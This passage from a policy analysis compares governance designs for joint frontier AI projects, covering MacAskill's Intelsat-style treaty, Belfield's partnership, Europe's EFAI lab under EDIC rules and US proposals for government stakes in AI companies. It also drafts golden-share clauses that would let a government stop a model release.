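MacAskill's plan includes two physical checks on the United States that are not in the treaty text. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to "kill switches" for the data centres. The plan does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone or several would have to act together. A switch that one leader could use alone would be the strongest stop authority in any of the projects so far, stronger than a veto at ITER, because it would work on a model already running. Requiring several leaders to act together would make it much weaker.

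The other check is to encrypt the model weights so that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill suggests a cryptographic method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The key is one point on a curve, and each founder receives a different point on the same curve. Just as two points fix a straight line, six points fix a polynomial curve of degree five. Any six founders can therefore reconstruct the curve and find the key, while five learn nothing about it.

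This protects a stored model better than a running one. Computers need the decrypted weights to run a model, so once six founders had agreed to deploy it, whoever controlled the data centre might be able to copy the weights. Chips that keep the weights sealed even from the chips' operator would reduce this risk, but the founders would then have to trust the chips.

### Belfield's partnership, stage by stage

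Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives America's partners less formal power. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI and chip companies. The closest precedent in Belfield's view is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which an American company builds with money and parts from allied countries. The partnership would grow in five stages:

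1. **Agreement.** The partners settle the funding, the companies and the sites, and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it exists.
2. **Pilot.** They build a computing cluster and train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training.
3. **Expansion.** If the pilot works, they pay for a larger cluster and another model, and repeat the decision every year or two.
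4. **Absorption.** Chipmakers sell the best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, so private and national projects have to join it or build smaller models.
5. **Agreements with adversaries.** China and other rivals stay outside, but the partnership shares some information and may accept inspections to reassure them.

Belfield considers joint control by vote or consensus unlikely, because it could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. The US government would probably make the final decisions, including on deployment, after notifying and consulting its partners. The main computing cluster would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Partner countries could use the model over the internet, or licensed bodies in each country could receive the weights and offer the model themselves. An international agency might monitor those bodies for illegal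 copying and dangerous alterations.

Allies could still complain or leave. Belfield thinks the threat of leaving would make Washington govern in a way most partners could accept. The threat is strongest in the first and third stages, when the project needs new money. It is much weaker once a model exists, because a country that leaves cannot take back its share of an American data centre or prevent a release planned for the following week.

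The same paper contains two ideas that would give outsiders more power, though Belfield does not make either a condition of the partnership. One is to require regulators' approval for large training runs and high-risk releases, although an American regulator would then be judging a project led by its own government. The other is to use chips that cannot start a training run until several parties have approved it cryptographically, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. This would give allies control over the decision that MacAskill's draft appears to leave to a simple majority.

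### Whether the allies' votes would matter

Under MacAskill's draft, the United States would need 14.7 of the other owners' 48 points to reach a two-thirds majority, or about 31%. That is close to the 32% (12.5 of 39) it needed in 1964 under the rule for Intelsat's first years. The draft has no equivalent of the sixty-day clause, so a block on release would not lapse with time.

The other founders' power to block a release depends on which version of the plan the members adopt. In MacAskill's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine could stop a release. The treaty text omits this condition, so the United States could approve a release over the objections of all eight other founders if enough later investors supported it.

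It is also unclear from the treaty text whether nonvoting shares count toward the total. If they don't, and companies bought the entire 23% of nonvoting shares on offer, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so it could release a model or publish the weights without any ally's support. Fixing the American vote at 52% of the total, as the summary seems to intend, would prevent this, as would the founders' condition.

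In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought responds to the complaint that the United States would control too much. It argues that other countries can provide most of the benefits of a joint project by having real influence over a few decisions, and that leaving daily decisions to Washington makes the project quicker and more acceptable to the Americans. MacAskill concedes that the arrangement gives most of the world's population little say, but thinks it may be the best the United States would accept.

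The strongest argument for limited influence is that it guards against dictatorship. A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar 2026) gives a simple model in which there is a 20% chance that a democratic leader has authoritarian ambitions. If *n* leaders would all have to cooperate to turn the project into a dictatorship, the chance that they all have such ambitions is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders.

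The result depends on how many governments a would-be dictator needs. For a decision that a simple majority can settle, *n* is one and the protection disappears. The model also assumes that the leaders' ambitions are unrelated, but political movements cross borders. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader who commented on the note, similarly warned that several democracies could fail together and that a single project would then be a single point of failure.

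MacAskill and Hadshar's best protection is therefore the rule on what the AI may do. Constraints on the models' instructions are a major decision, and the draft's example is that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. If that constraint held, a leader who controlled daily operations would still not have an obedient AI. But the constraint would have to survive every later training run, and the United States could start those alone.

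### One project or several

The main purpose of MacAskill's plan is to create a monopoly. A project without close rivals could slow down at dangerous moments, and even a pause of a few months might be very valuable. It would also have fewer copies of its models to guard. But a pause is not on the list of major decisions either, so the allies would give up their own frontier research to make a pause possible, and only Washington could order one.

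The opposite worry is that a single project would concentrate power. Hadshar and another researcher, Tom Davidson, raise it in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which judges centralisation "probably net bad", though with great uncertainty. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the danger, acknowledges that many competing developers might find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Belfield accepts that the partnership could reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to one, with less variety and more bureaucracy, but argues that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies.

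These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Hadshar and Davidson compared one Western project with several, while the Intelsat plan is mainly an attempt to improve on a single American project. Adding allies with some real vetoes would probably help if Washington were going to centralise AI anyway, but otherwise the plan might create the concentration of power that its checks are meant to contain. According to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill has become "more hesitant" since first writing the plan, because AI may speed up its own development less dramatically than once seemed likely, and because commercial pressure may lead companies to work out how to keep AI under control.

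Intelsat's record gives little support to the proposed AI monopoly. Intelsat kept most of the market for over a decade, partly because satellites were difficult to build and launch, but its members later set up rivals. Anyone enforcing the AI ban would have to detect hidden training runs and punish powerful members. Enforcement is a major decision under the draft, so the United States could block any action against itself.

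A joint project might also leak its technology. In an EA Forum discussion of the report, reproduced at *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader argued that it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading among many members. The reply was that the project could limit its membership, demand strong security and share only encrypted pieces of the weights, whereas the satellite agreements had shared technical information freely. Countries with a stake would also have less reason to build their own models. These measures leave fewer places from which a model could leak, but every founder with a data centre would still be a target for spies.

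### Whether Washington would join

The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips from MacAskill's project. If it refused, the allies could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today. They would be more credible if governments thought that AGI was close and that whoever built it first might dominate everyone else. The threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

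The 52% vote and the simple majority for daily decisions would require the smallest concessions from the United States, while the kill switches and shared custody of the weights would give allies power they could use without American consent. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those. An ally could then weaken the project in protest, but the American half of the computers would keep running.

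Intelsat is some evidence against Belfield's view that Washington would refuse to share decisions by vote. In 1964 the United States had a commanding lead and still accepted that it could not choose a satellite or approve a launch without allied support. It gave up its majority nine years later. But its armed forces had their own satellites, which Intelsat's rules did not cover. MacAskill's draft has no such exception, so the Pentagon would need the project's approval to train its own very large model. If American negotiators got the exemption they had in the 1971 treaty, the ban on outside training would not cover the country most able to break it.

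## The European Future AI Initiative and the plans for shared labs

MacAskill's international project is only a proposal, but seven European governments launched a shared AI laboratory on 2 December 2026. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) will be a non-profit lab with public and private partners. Its planned legal form guarantees the states most of the votes. The lab's statutes will determine whether those votes cover training runs or releases, but the body that would adopt the statutes did not yet legally exist at the launch.

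### What the partners launched

According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission. They want the lab to do research that is too slow to pay off for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have. They also hope it will produce new European companies.

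The lab starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. The participating countries also plan to give the lab 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, for five years. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, a little under half of the roughly 24,000 in the German supercomputer JUPITER.

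A rough calculation shows what the lab could train with this. Suppose the chips match Nvidia's H100, a common model from 2022 that can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that training achieves a third of that speed. One year's allocation would then provide

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations × ⅓ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

About a month of this computing power would take a model past 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The full five years would still fall short of the 10²⁷ operations above which MacAskill's draft treaty would require permission. Newer chips are several times faster, and the lab could buy more computing power with its private money, but it will probably not match the largest American training runs soon.

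The plan took more than a year to reach this point. The Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, and an Expert Forum advised on it. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, the forum's members came from AI developers, industry, investors, research institutes, think tanks and governments, so some may have had a commercial interest in how the lab would work. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, names only France, Germany and the Commission as sponsors and gives the first quarter of 2026 as the launch date. By December the number of founding states had grown to seven. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

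*EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) listed the early research priorities in February. They included reinforcement learning, AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for robots, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. The lab would do pre-commercial research and leave products to spin-out companies.

Under that division, the lab would not handle public releases, but its work could still be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release, and a non-profit lab that never sold anything could have the same accident. Its partners would need a say over training and testing even if they expected the spin-outs to handle every launch.

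### What an EDIC requires

The founders plan to run the lab as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the European Union created in 2022 for digital projects run by several member states. At least three states must belong. A state becomes a voting member by contributing money or something else of value, so computing time would qualify. States that contribute nothing can join as observers without a vote.

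Companies, non-EU countries and international organisations may become members if the statutes allow it. The member states together must hold a majority of the votes, however much the other members pay. EFAI's private partners could therefore supply most of the money but could not outvote the states if the states voted together.

The states may not stay united, and the rule does not prevent private partners from holding a veto. The table gives four possible sets of statutes, on the assumption that the seven states share their votes equally and the private partners vote together.

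| Private partners' votes | Majority required | States the partners need to pass a decision | States they need to block one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | More than half | They have no vote | They have no vote |
| 49% | More than half | 1 | 1 |
| 49% | Two-thirds | 3 | None |
| 30% | Two-thirds | 4 | 1 |

In the second row, each state has about 7.3% of the votes, so the companies and any one government can pass a decision against the other six. In the third row, the companies can block a decision that all seven governments support. A higher threshold normally protects small partners, but here it would mainly protect the companies. The founders could avoid this by keeping private partners out of the assembly, as CERN does, or by letting only the states vote on safety.

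EDIC rules require an assembly of members, which has full decision-making powers and adopts the budget, and a director, whom the assembly appoints to run the consortium and represent it in law. The rules otherwise leave the division of work to the statutes. If the statutes do not reserve release decisions for the assembly, the director would probably make them as part of daily management. The assembly could still overrule the director, but only if it learned about the plan and met in time.

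The Commission takes part in the assembly's discussions but has no vote. It gains a veto when a centrally managed EU programme provides funding, but only over decisions that relate solely to the activities such programmes finance. If the lab trained a model partly with EU money and partly with money from Schwarz Digits or AMD, it is unclear whether the veto would cover the model's release. The veto also applies only to assembly decisions, so it would not cover a release that the director approved alone.

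The Commission has more influence at the beginning, because it decides whether to set up the EDIC. It checks the application against the legal requirements and considers practical matters such as the project's administration. The legal requirements don't cover dangerous capabilities. If the Commission refused, the states could still form a consortium by ordinary agreement, but without the benefits of an EDIC. To object to a later change to the voting rules, the Commission must explain within sixty days how the change breaks the EDIC rules.

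### What outsiders will be able to see

An EDIC's assembly must publish its decisions within fifteen days. This makes it much more open than Galileo's security board, and would let outsiders find out who had approved a model if the assembly made that decision. The rule does not cover the director's decisions.

The voting rules may remain unpublished. The statutes must include them, along with rules on the ownership of intellectual property and other assets, but the Commission has to publish only the parts that cover the name, seat, duration, winding-up, liability and taxes.

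The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) set up the Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium that supports shared open-source software. The annex to the decision gives €300 as the minimum purchase for certain tax exemptions but omits the voting rules. It provides that the assembly can wind up the consortium "in accordance with Article 13", but does not reproduce that article. If EFAI's founders publish no more than this, outsiders will not know who can stop a training run.

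The same example gives an idea of the timetable. Four states applied on 8 July 2025, and the Commission approved the consortium 113 days later, on 29 October. The members then unanimously chose Laurent Rojey as director, due to start on 1 April 2026, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). If EFAI had applied on the day of its launch and moved at the same speed, it would have approval in late March 2027 and a director in post in late August. The Commission has promised to fast-track approval, and the partners could choose a director earlier. If neither happens, the lab could start work before its permanent management is in place.

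EFAI already has an advisory committee. Its members include Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The committee will have no stop authority unless the statutes grant it.

### Who pays if the lab causes harm

An EDIC is easier to sue than CERN because the EDIC rules do not give it CERN's general immunity from lawsuits, although the tax rules treat it as an international organisation. The law of the country where an EDIC has its seat determines which courts hear disputes, including those with outsiders.

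Claimants who win a case might not receive much compensation. The consortium is liable for its own debts, and its members are liable only up to what they have contributed, unless the statutes set a higher limit. The EU is not liable. The Digital Commons EDIC must insure against the risks of its activities, and EFAI's founders could adopt the same clause. However, insurers might refuse to cover an AI accident that spread across many companies, much as insurance for victims of a Galileo failure was unavailable in 2006. Governments that wanted to cover more of their lab's debts would have to accept a larger fixed liability in the statutes.

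The rules for closing the lab could also matter. When the Digital Commons EDIC closes, its members will divide any remaining assets in proportion to their contributions, unless another body takes over its work. The same clause would suit EFAI badly because the lab's most valuable assets might be model weights, which every member could copy in full. If the private partners were members, they could also have the strongest claim, because they had paid the most. The founders would need a separate rule on who may keep the weights and under what conditions.

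### Open science and spin-out companies

The launch announcement promises research "based on open science". This usually means publishing papers, data and code so that others can check and reuse them, but it doesn't necessarily include releasing model weights. A lab can publish a new training method but withhold the model it trained, or release a small model but withhold the large one. The founders will have to decide what "open" covers before the labs develop their first dangerous model, because researchers will reasonably treat the word as a promise.

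Spin-outs create a second way for a model to leave the lab. If a team developed an agent at EFAI, formed a company and raised money from investors, the new company would decide whether to release the agent. The assembly would have no vote, even though the states had paid for the research.

EFAI could keep some control by retaining ownership of the weights and licensing them to the company only on agreed terms, such as outside testing before release and a duty to withdraw the model on request. Investors would pay less for a company if a public body could make it withdraw its model, so the founders would have to choose between more startups and more control. A spin-out that sold a general-purpose model would also fall under the EU's AI Act, which exempts models built solely for research.

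### The Joint Undertaking and the plan for a "CERN for AI"

The Centre for Future Generations had proposed a much larger project in *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost about €30 to €35 billion in its first three years. EFAI's opening budget, spread over five years, is roughly a fiftieth of that per year, not counting the free computing time. The think tank chose a Joint Undertaking as the legal form, which the EU also used for Galileo's failed concession.

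| | EDIC | Joint Undertaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets it up | The Commission, at the request of at least three states | The Council of ministers, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Who votes | Contributing states, plus other members if the statutes allow it | Whoever the founding regulation names |
| The Commission's power | No vote, and a veto limited to EU-funded activities | Often half the votes |
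| Voting rules | The Commission need not publish them | The founding regulation contains them |
| Harm to outsiders | Courts that the host country's law designates | The EU's Court of Justice, apart from contract disputes |

Joint Undertakings differ in who holds the votes. In EuroHPC, which buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers, the Commission has half the votes and the participating states have the other half, while companies only advise. In the Innovative Health Initiative, which funds medical research, the Commission has half and industry associations have the other half. In both, no decision can pass without the Commission. A Joint Undertaking would therefore suit governments that trust the Commission with a veto, while an EDIC suits those that want to keep the decision among themselves.

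A Joint Undertaking takes longer to set up than an EDIC. The Council needed about eight months to adopt the first EuroHPC regulation in 2018 and ten for the second in 2021, compared with less than four for the Digital Commons EDIC. The EU treaty also allows Joint Undertakings only for EU research, development and demonstration programmes. A laboratory fits that limit, but it is doubtful that a Joint Undertaking could sell a commercial AI service for long.

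EFAI may have to deal with a Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC, though it will not be one itself. EuroHPC owns or co-owns many of Europe's largest public computers and controls part of the computing time on them. If EFAI's 100 million hours came partly from those machines, EuroHPC's board could limit a training run by withholding hours, whatever EFAI's assembly had decided. That would be a crude form of stop authority, effective before or during training but not after a release.

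*Building CERN for AI* leaves ultimate control with the member states but adds two expert boards, one for Mission Alignment and one for Scaling and Deployment. The Scaling and Deployment Board would cover most of the decisions that carry risk. It could decide whether to begin a larger training run, whether to continue after a warning sign, when staff may use a model in their own work, and whether outsiders may use the model or receive its weights. The Mission Alignment Board could decide whether a project still served the public purpose the states had funded. If a defence ministry or a sponsor wanted a special version of a model, the Scaling and Deployment Board might find it safe and the Mission Alignment Board might still object.

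The power of these boards would depend on the rules their founders set. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can only make recommendations. An expert board with the authority to stop a project's next step would need binding decisions, members whom the lab's director could not remove, and a rule that the step does not go ahead without the board's approval. It would also need its own staff to follow the managers' smaller decisions between meetings.

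Member states would probably insist on a power to override the expert boards. If a simple majority were enough, the states could overrule the boards whenever they were impatient. A better rule might let the states stop a step the boards had approved, but require a large majority, published reasons and a waiting period to allow one the boards had refused. EFAI's founders could write such boards into an EDIC's statutes, because the rules require at least two bodies and allow more.

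The argument against the boards is that they would slow down a lab that is already behind its rivals. The Centre for Future Generations itself wanted "agile governance" for the smaller initiative, along with a clear mission, good resource sharing, strong security and leaders with both technical and political skill. However, a lab with EFAI's computing power will rarely start a run large enough to need a full review, so under a threshold based on size or capability, most of the research would go ahead without one.

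### A company instead of a laboratory

Others want Europe or a wider group of countries to build AI products as well as do research. The Oxford *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* and a policy brief calling for an "Airbus for AI" both propose this, in response to the worry that most countries will depend on AI from the United States and China.

A shared company would have advantages over EFAI. It could earn money and would not have to hand its best work to spin-outs, so the partners would keep their rights over deployment after the work left the laboratory. But its managers would face customers and competitors, and the partner governments would want it to succeed. The A400M aircraft programme illustrates the risk, since governments paid billions more to keep it going.

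The early Airbus is also a poor guide to controlling AI. A wing built in Britain was of little use without the rest of the aircraft, but any partner with a complete copy of a model's weights can deploy the model alone. If a joint company gave each partner a copy, as Airbus gave each partner a share of the manufacturing, it would lose joint control immediately. It would be better to divide the chips, data and staff among the partners and keep the weights in one organisation, with access for all partners.

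### Fixing the release in advance

A public funder in Europe can also avoid a release vote by deciding on release before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge makes open release a condition of its support, and the EUROPA consortium has promised an open model.

An earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, worked similarly. In 2024 the Commission chose four companies, from France, Spain, Belgium and Latvia, to train language models on European supercomputers. Each received two million GPU hours, a fiftieth of what EFAI expects every year. In return, the Commission expected them to release their models for non-commercial use within a year or publish their research findings.

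This method gives the public something for its money and prevents any company from taking a publicly funded model private. Independent researchers can examine the model for faults, and partners cannot deadlock over a release they have already agreed to. For models well behind the frontier, it also adds little danger, because anyone who wanted to misuse one could download a stronger model.

If a funded model turns out to be more capable than anyone planned, the developer would still be under contract to publish it and might lose money by holding it back. In terms of the five questions, the funder in effect proposes and decides the release when it writes the call, and nobody can block the release later unless the contract provides for it.

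A funder could keep most of the benefits by making the promise to publish conditional. The EU already asks research grantees to make their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". A similar clause for models could require developers to publish the weights unless an independent tester found that doing so would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example. The developer would receive its full payment either way, so it would lose no funding by reporting a danger. The funder would have to name the tester and the threshold in the call for proposals, since a developer could otherwise use safety as an excuse to keep its model private.

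### Would a verification agency do more good?

One objection applies to all these labs. The most capable models come from companies in the United States and, some months behind, China. A European lab's rules, however good, would govern only its own models, and nothing in EFAI's statutes could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. On this view, governments should spend their money and political effort on an agency that checks what every developer is doing, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civil nuclear sites. Cost would not be an obstacle, since the IAEA's inspection work costs its regular budget roughly €150 million a year, about as much as EFAI's private partners have pledged.

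The main reply is that seven European governments can start a lab by themselves, while an agency needs the consent of the countries it would inspect. The nuclear precedent is discouraging because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept full inspections. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would not cover nearly all frontier AI development. Routine inspections can also miss what a country hides, as they did in Iraq, where inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

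Supporters of a lab also argue that inspectors need experience of training large models, which few people outside the companies have. This is true, but a lab is only one way to get that experience. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models without building its own, and METR has worked inside OpenAI. If expertise were the only aim, a testing institute would be cheaper.

A stronger argument is that a shared lab could be the first place to try inspection. Its owners include several governments that have to satisfy one another, and it has fewer trade secrets than a company. The owners could let outside inspectors confirm the size of its training runs, check its tests and watch how it stores its weights, then offer the methods that worked to others. Belfield's paper proposes an international agency and a joint development partnership side by side.

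The shared lab and the inspectorate should stay separate, though. If the lab employed the inspectors, rival developers would not open their data centres to them, and the lab would be inspecting itself. The Galileo Joint Undertaking failed at a similar task when it had to supervise ESA, one of its own founders.

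## The United States: government shares in private AI companies

The founders of the European lab can settle their voting rules before anyone trains a model, but the leading US developers already have founders, investors and boards. A government that wanted a say in these companies would have to fit into an existing structure. Three ideas for public ownership became known in June and July 2026, from President Donald Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders, and only Sanders's plan would clearly give the government votes.

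### Two plans for money and one for votes

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make it a partner of the AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would donate shares to a fund, which might pay a dividend to households. Officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. As reported, the plan included no votes or board seats. The White House had published no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

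OpenAI's offer became known on 2 July, when the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. OpenAI wanted other American developers to give similar stakes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* says that Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest.

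Unless the parties added special rights, a 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government no say over model releases, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. But the government would benefit financially if the company grew. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion.

Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would take half of each large AI company and use the votes.

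| | Trump's idea | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the stake | Unspecified | 5% | 50% |
| Would companies have a choice? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Votes | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes |
| Board seats | None mentioned | None mentioned | As many as the shares can elect |
| Latest known position | No terms published | No agreement announced | In committee |

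Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. Trump's idea and OpenAI's offer, as reported, would only redistribute gains. Sanders wants to use a single set of shares for both purposes.

### What half of a company would buy

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose what it calls a tax, which companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, so an investor's 20% stake would fall to 10%. Whenever the company issued more shares, the government would receive an equal number.

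The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company that also did other business, such as Google or Microsoft, would have to split off its AI work within ninety days, before the government took its half.

The new shares would come in proportion from every class of stock, including classes with extra votes. At Anthropic, for example, the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a special share. If each class kept its present weight, the founders would be left with 25.05%, and the government would hold half of all the votes. Half is not a majority, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie, but the government would usually win because many small shareholders don't vote.

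A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the votes. The President would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

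The bill also frees the commission's nominees from the usual duty to put the company first. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so against the interests of other shareholders, and nobody could sue them for it.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises that the commission would use its shares to block harmful decisions. The shares might not be enough to let the public stop a dangerous model. Half the directors could block any decision that needed the board's approval, but a release might not need it. They would need at least one more vote to require board approval for releases, or to dismiss a chief executive who ignored them.

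A clause about competition could do more damage to the bill's purpose. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their conduct. Suppose the commission thought that every developer should delay models with a certain hacking ability. Voting for the same delay at OpenAI and Anthropic might break the rule, while voting for it at only one would give the other a competitive advantage. A public owner of half the industry is unusually well placed to slow all the companies at once, but the clause seems to forbid that.

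The fund's payments could also lead the commission to favour growth. They would be worth up to 5% of the fund's value a year, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise this money. If it didn't sell any, much of the money would have to come from dividends, which fast-growing companies rarely pay. Commissioners under pressure to send out cheques would have reason to want profitable releases.

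Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but the bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so someone would have to reintroduce it. Trump could still veto it, though he told reporters in June that the two plans "aren't that far apart" on economics. The Congressional Research Service considers a constitutional challenge possible, and the obvious argument for companies is that the government would be taking their property without paying. Altman, who met Sanders in June, was "not enthusiastic", the senator said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*.

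### Intel and US Steel

The federal government has held company shares before, but usually as part of a rescue. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* lists stakes in a failing bank in 1984 and General Motors after the 2008 crash, and warrants in airlines during the pandemic. It notes that the government generally planned to exit once the crisis had passed. The recent stakes have no such endpoint. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the government now has a share.

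In August 2025 the government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* reports that the government converted $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not received, plus $3.2 billion from a secure-chip programme, into 433.3 million shares. Two months earlier, Japan's Nippon Steel had bought US Steel after the government approved the sale in return for a golden share.

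| | Intel | US Steel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government holds | 9.9% of the ordinary shares | One golden share |
| Claim on profits | The same as other shareholders' | None |
| Ordinary votes | Yes, but it must vote with the board, with limited exceptions | None |
| Board seats | None | One independent director |
| Vetoes | None | A list of decisions |
| Right to buy more | 240.5 million shares at $20 each, if Intel's holding in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% | None |

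The Intel stake gives the government less influence than an ordinary investor with the same number of shares would have. The government gets no special right to information, and it has promised to vote with the board, which helps the managers. If every shareholder voted, defeating the board would take about 55.5% of the shares that the government does not hold. LPE Project concludes that the contract supplies public capital while prohibiting meaningful oversight.

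US Steel needs the consent of Trump, or of someone Trump names, before it takes any step on the list. Once Trump leaves office, the power passes to government departments. The veto covers decisions to:

- reduce, waive or delay the investments that Nippon Steel promised;
- change the company's name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- move its legal home, production or jobs out of the United States;
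- buy a competing American business;
- close or idle existing American plants, in certain cases;
- make certain changes in trade, labour and buying from abroad.

The government has already used this power. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the chief executive that the administration would not allow it, and the company reversed its decision without a formal veto. Applicants to Galileo's security board can similarly withdraw before the board refuses them.

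R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) argues that even a minority state holding works as control. The Intel case partly supports this, but Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive on 7 August 2025, two weeks before the government had any shares. The pressure came from the presidency and from grants the government had not yet paid, and the contract that followed gave the state fewer formal rights than it could have demanded.

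American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* makes a separate objection, that the government has never before taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms. Intel was struggling when the government took its stake. A government that owned part of the leading AI companies might protect them from newcomers, whose competition does much to keep the leaders from treating their customers badly.

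### A clause that would stop a release

Neither deal covers anything like a model release. US Steel's list, like the defence rights that France and Germany kept in Airbus, mostly concerns where a business operates and who owns it. Copying the list for AI could even be counterproductive, because the clause that lets the government keep a plant open would become a power to stop a developer from withdrawing a model.

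A golden share that dealt with releases might contain something like this:

> Without the prior written consent of the holder of the golden share, the Company and its affiliates shall not give any outside person access to a Covered Model, or publish, sell, license or transfer its parameters. If the holder does not reply within 30 days, the holder has refused consent.

The word "Affiliates" prevents the company from releasing the model through a subsidiary. Naming the parameters separately covers both an open-weight release and a sale of the weights to a foreign partner. Under the last sentence, silence counts as a refusal, as at ITER's hold points. Commercial contracts often treat silence as approval, which would let an agency with too few staff approve models it had not reviewed.

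"Covered Model" would be the hardest term to define. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but a developer can make a smaller model much more capable with further training. A threshold based on dangerous abilities matches the risk more closely, but somebody has to run the tests, and the company would know the results first. The definition would probably need both thresholds and a rule that a retrained model counts as new once its abilities have changed by an agreed amount.

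Even a well-drafted version would cover only releases, so it would miss training runs, internal use and models already on sale. The government could add a second clause:

> The Company shall suspend any training run, internal use or service on the holder's written order, and shall not resume without consent. The Company shall report to the holder, within 24 hours, any event that its own safety procedures class as serious.

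This would give the state a real stop authority, but it would still depend on the company recognising a serious event, which OpenAI was slow to do in the Hugging Face case. The consent requirement would not stop someone who stole the weights from using them. The clauses would also bind only the company that signed them, so a rival could release a similar model the next week.

They would also not cover a government that wanted a model released. The veto over US Steel belongs for now to one named politician, who can use it for any reason. A president with the same power over an AI company could approve a dangerous model to beat a foreign rival, or hold back a safe one because its maker had criticised the administration. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make such misuse harder, but US Steel's golden share is a poor template for either.

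### Who can say no at Anthropic

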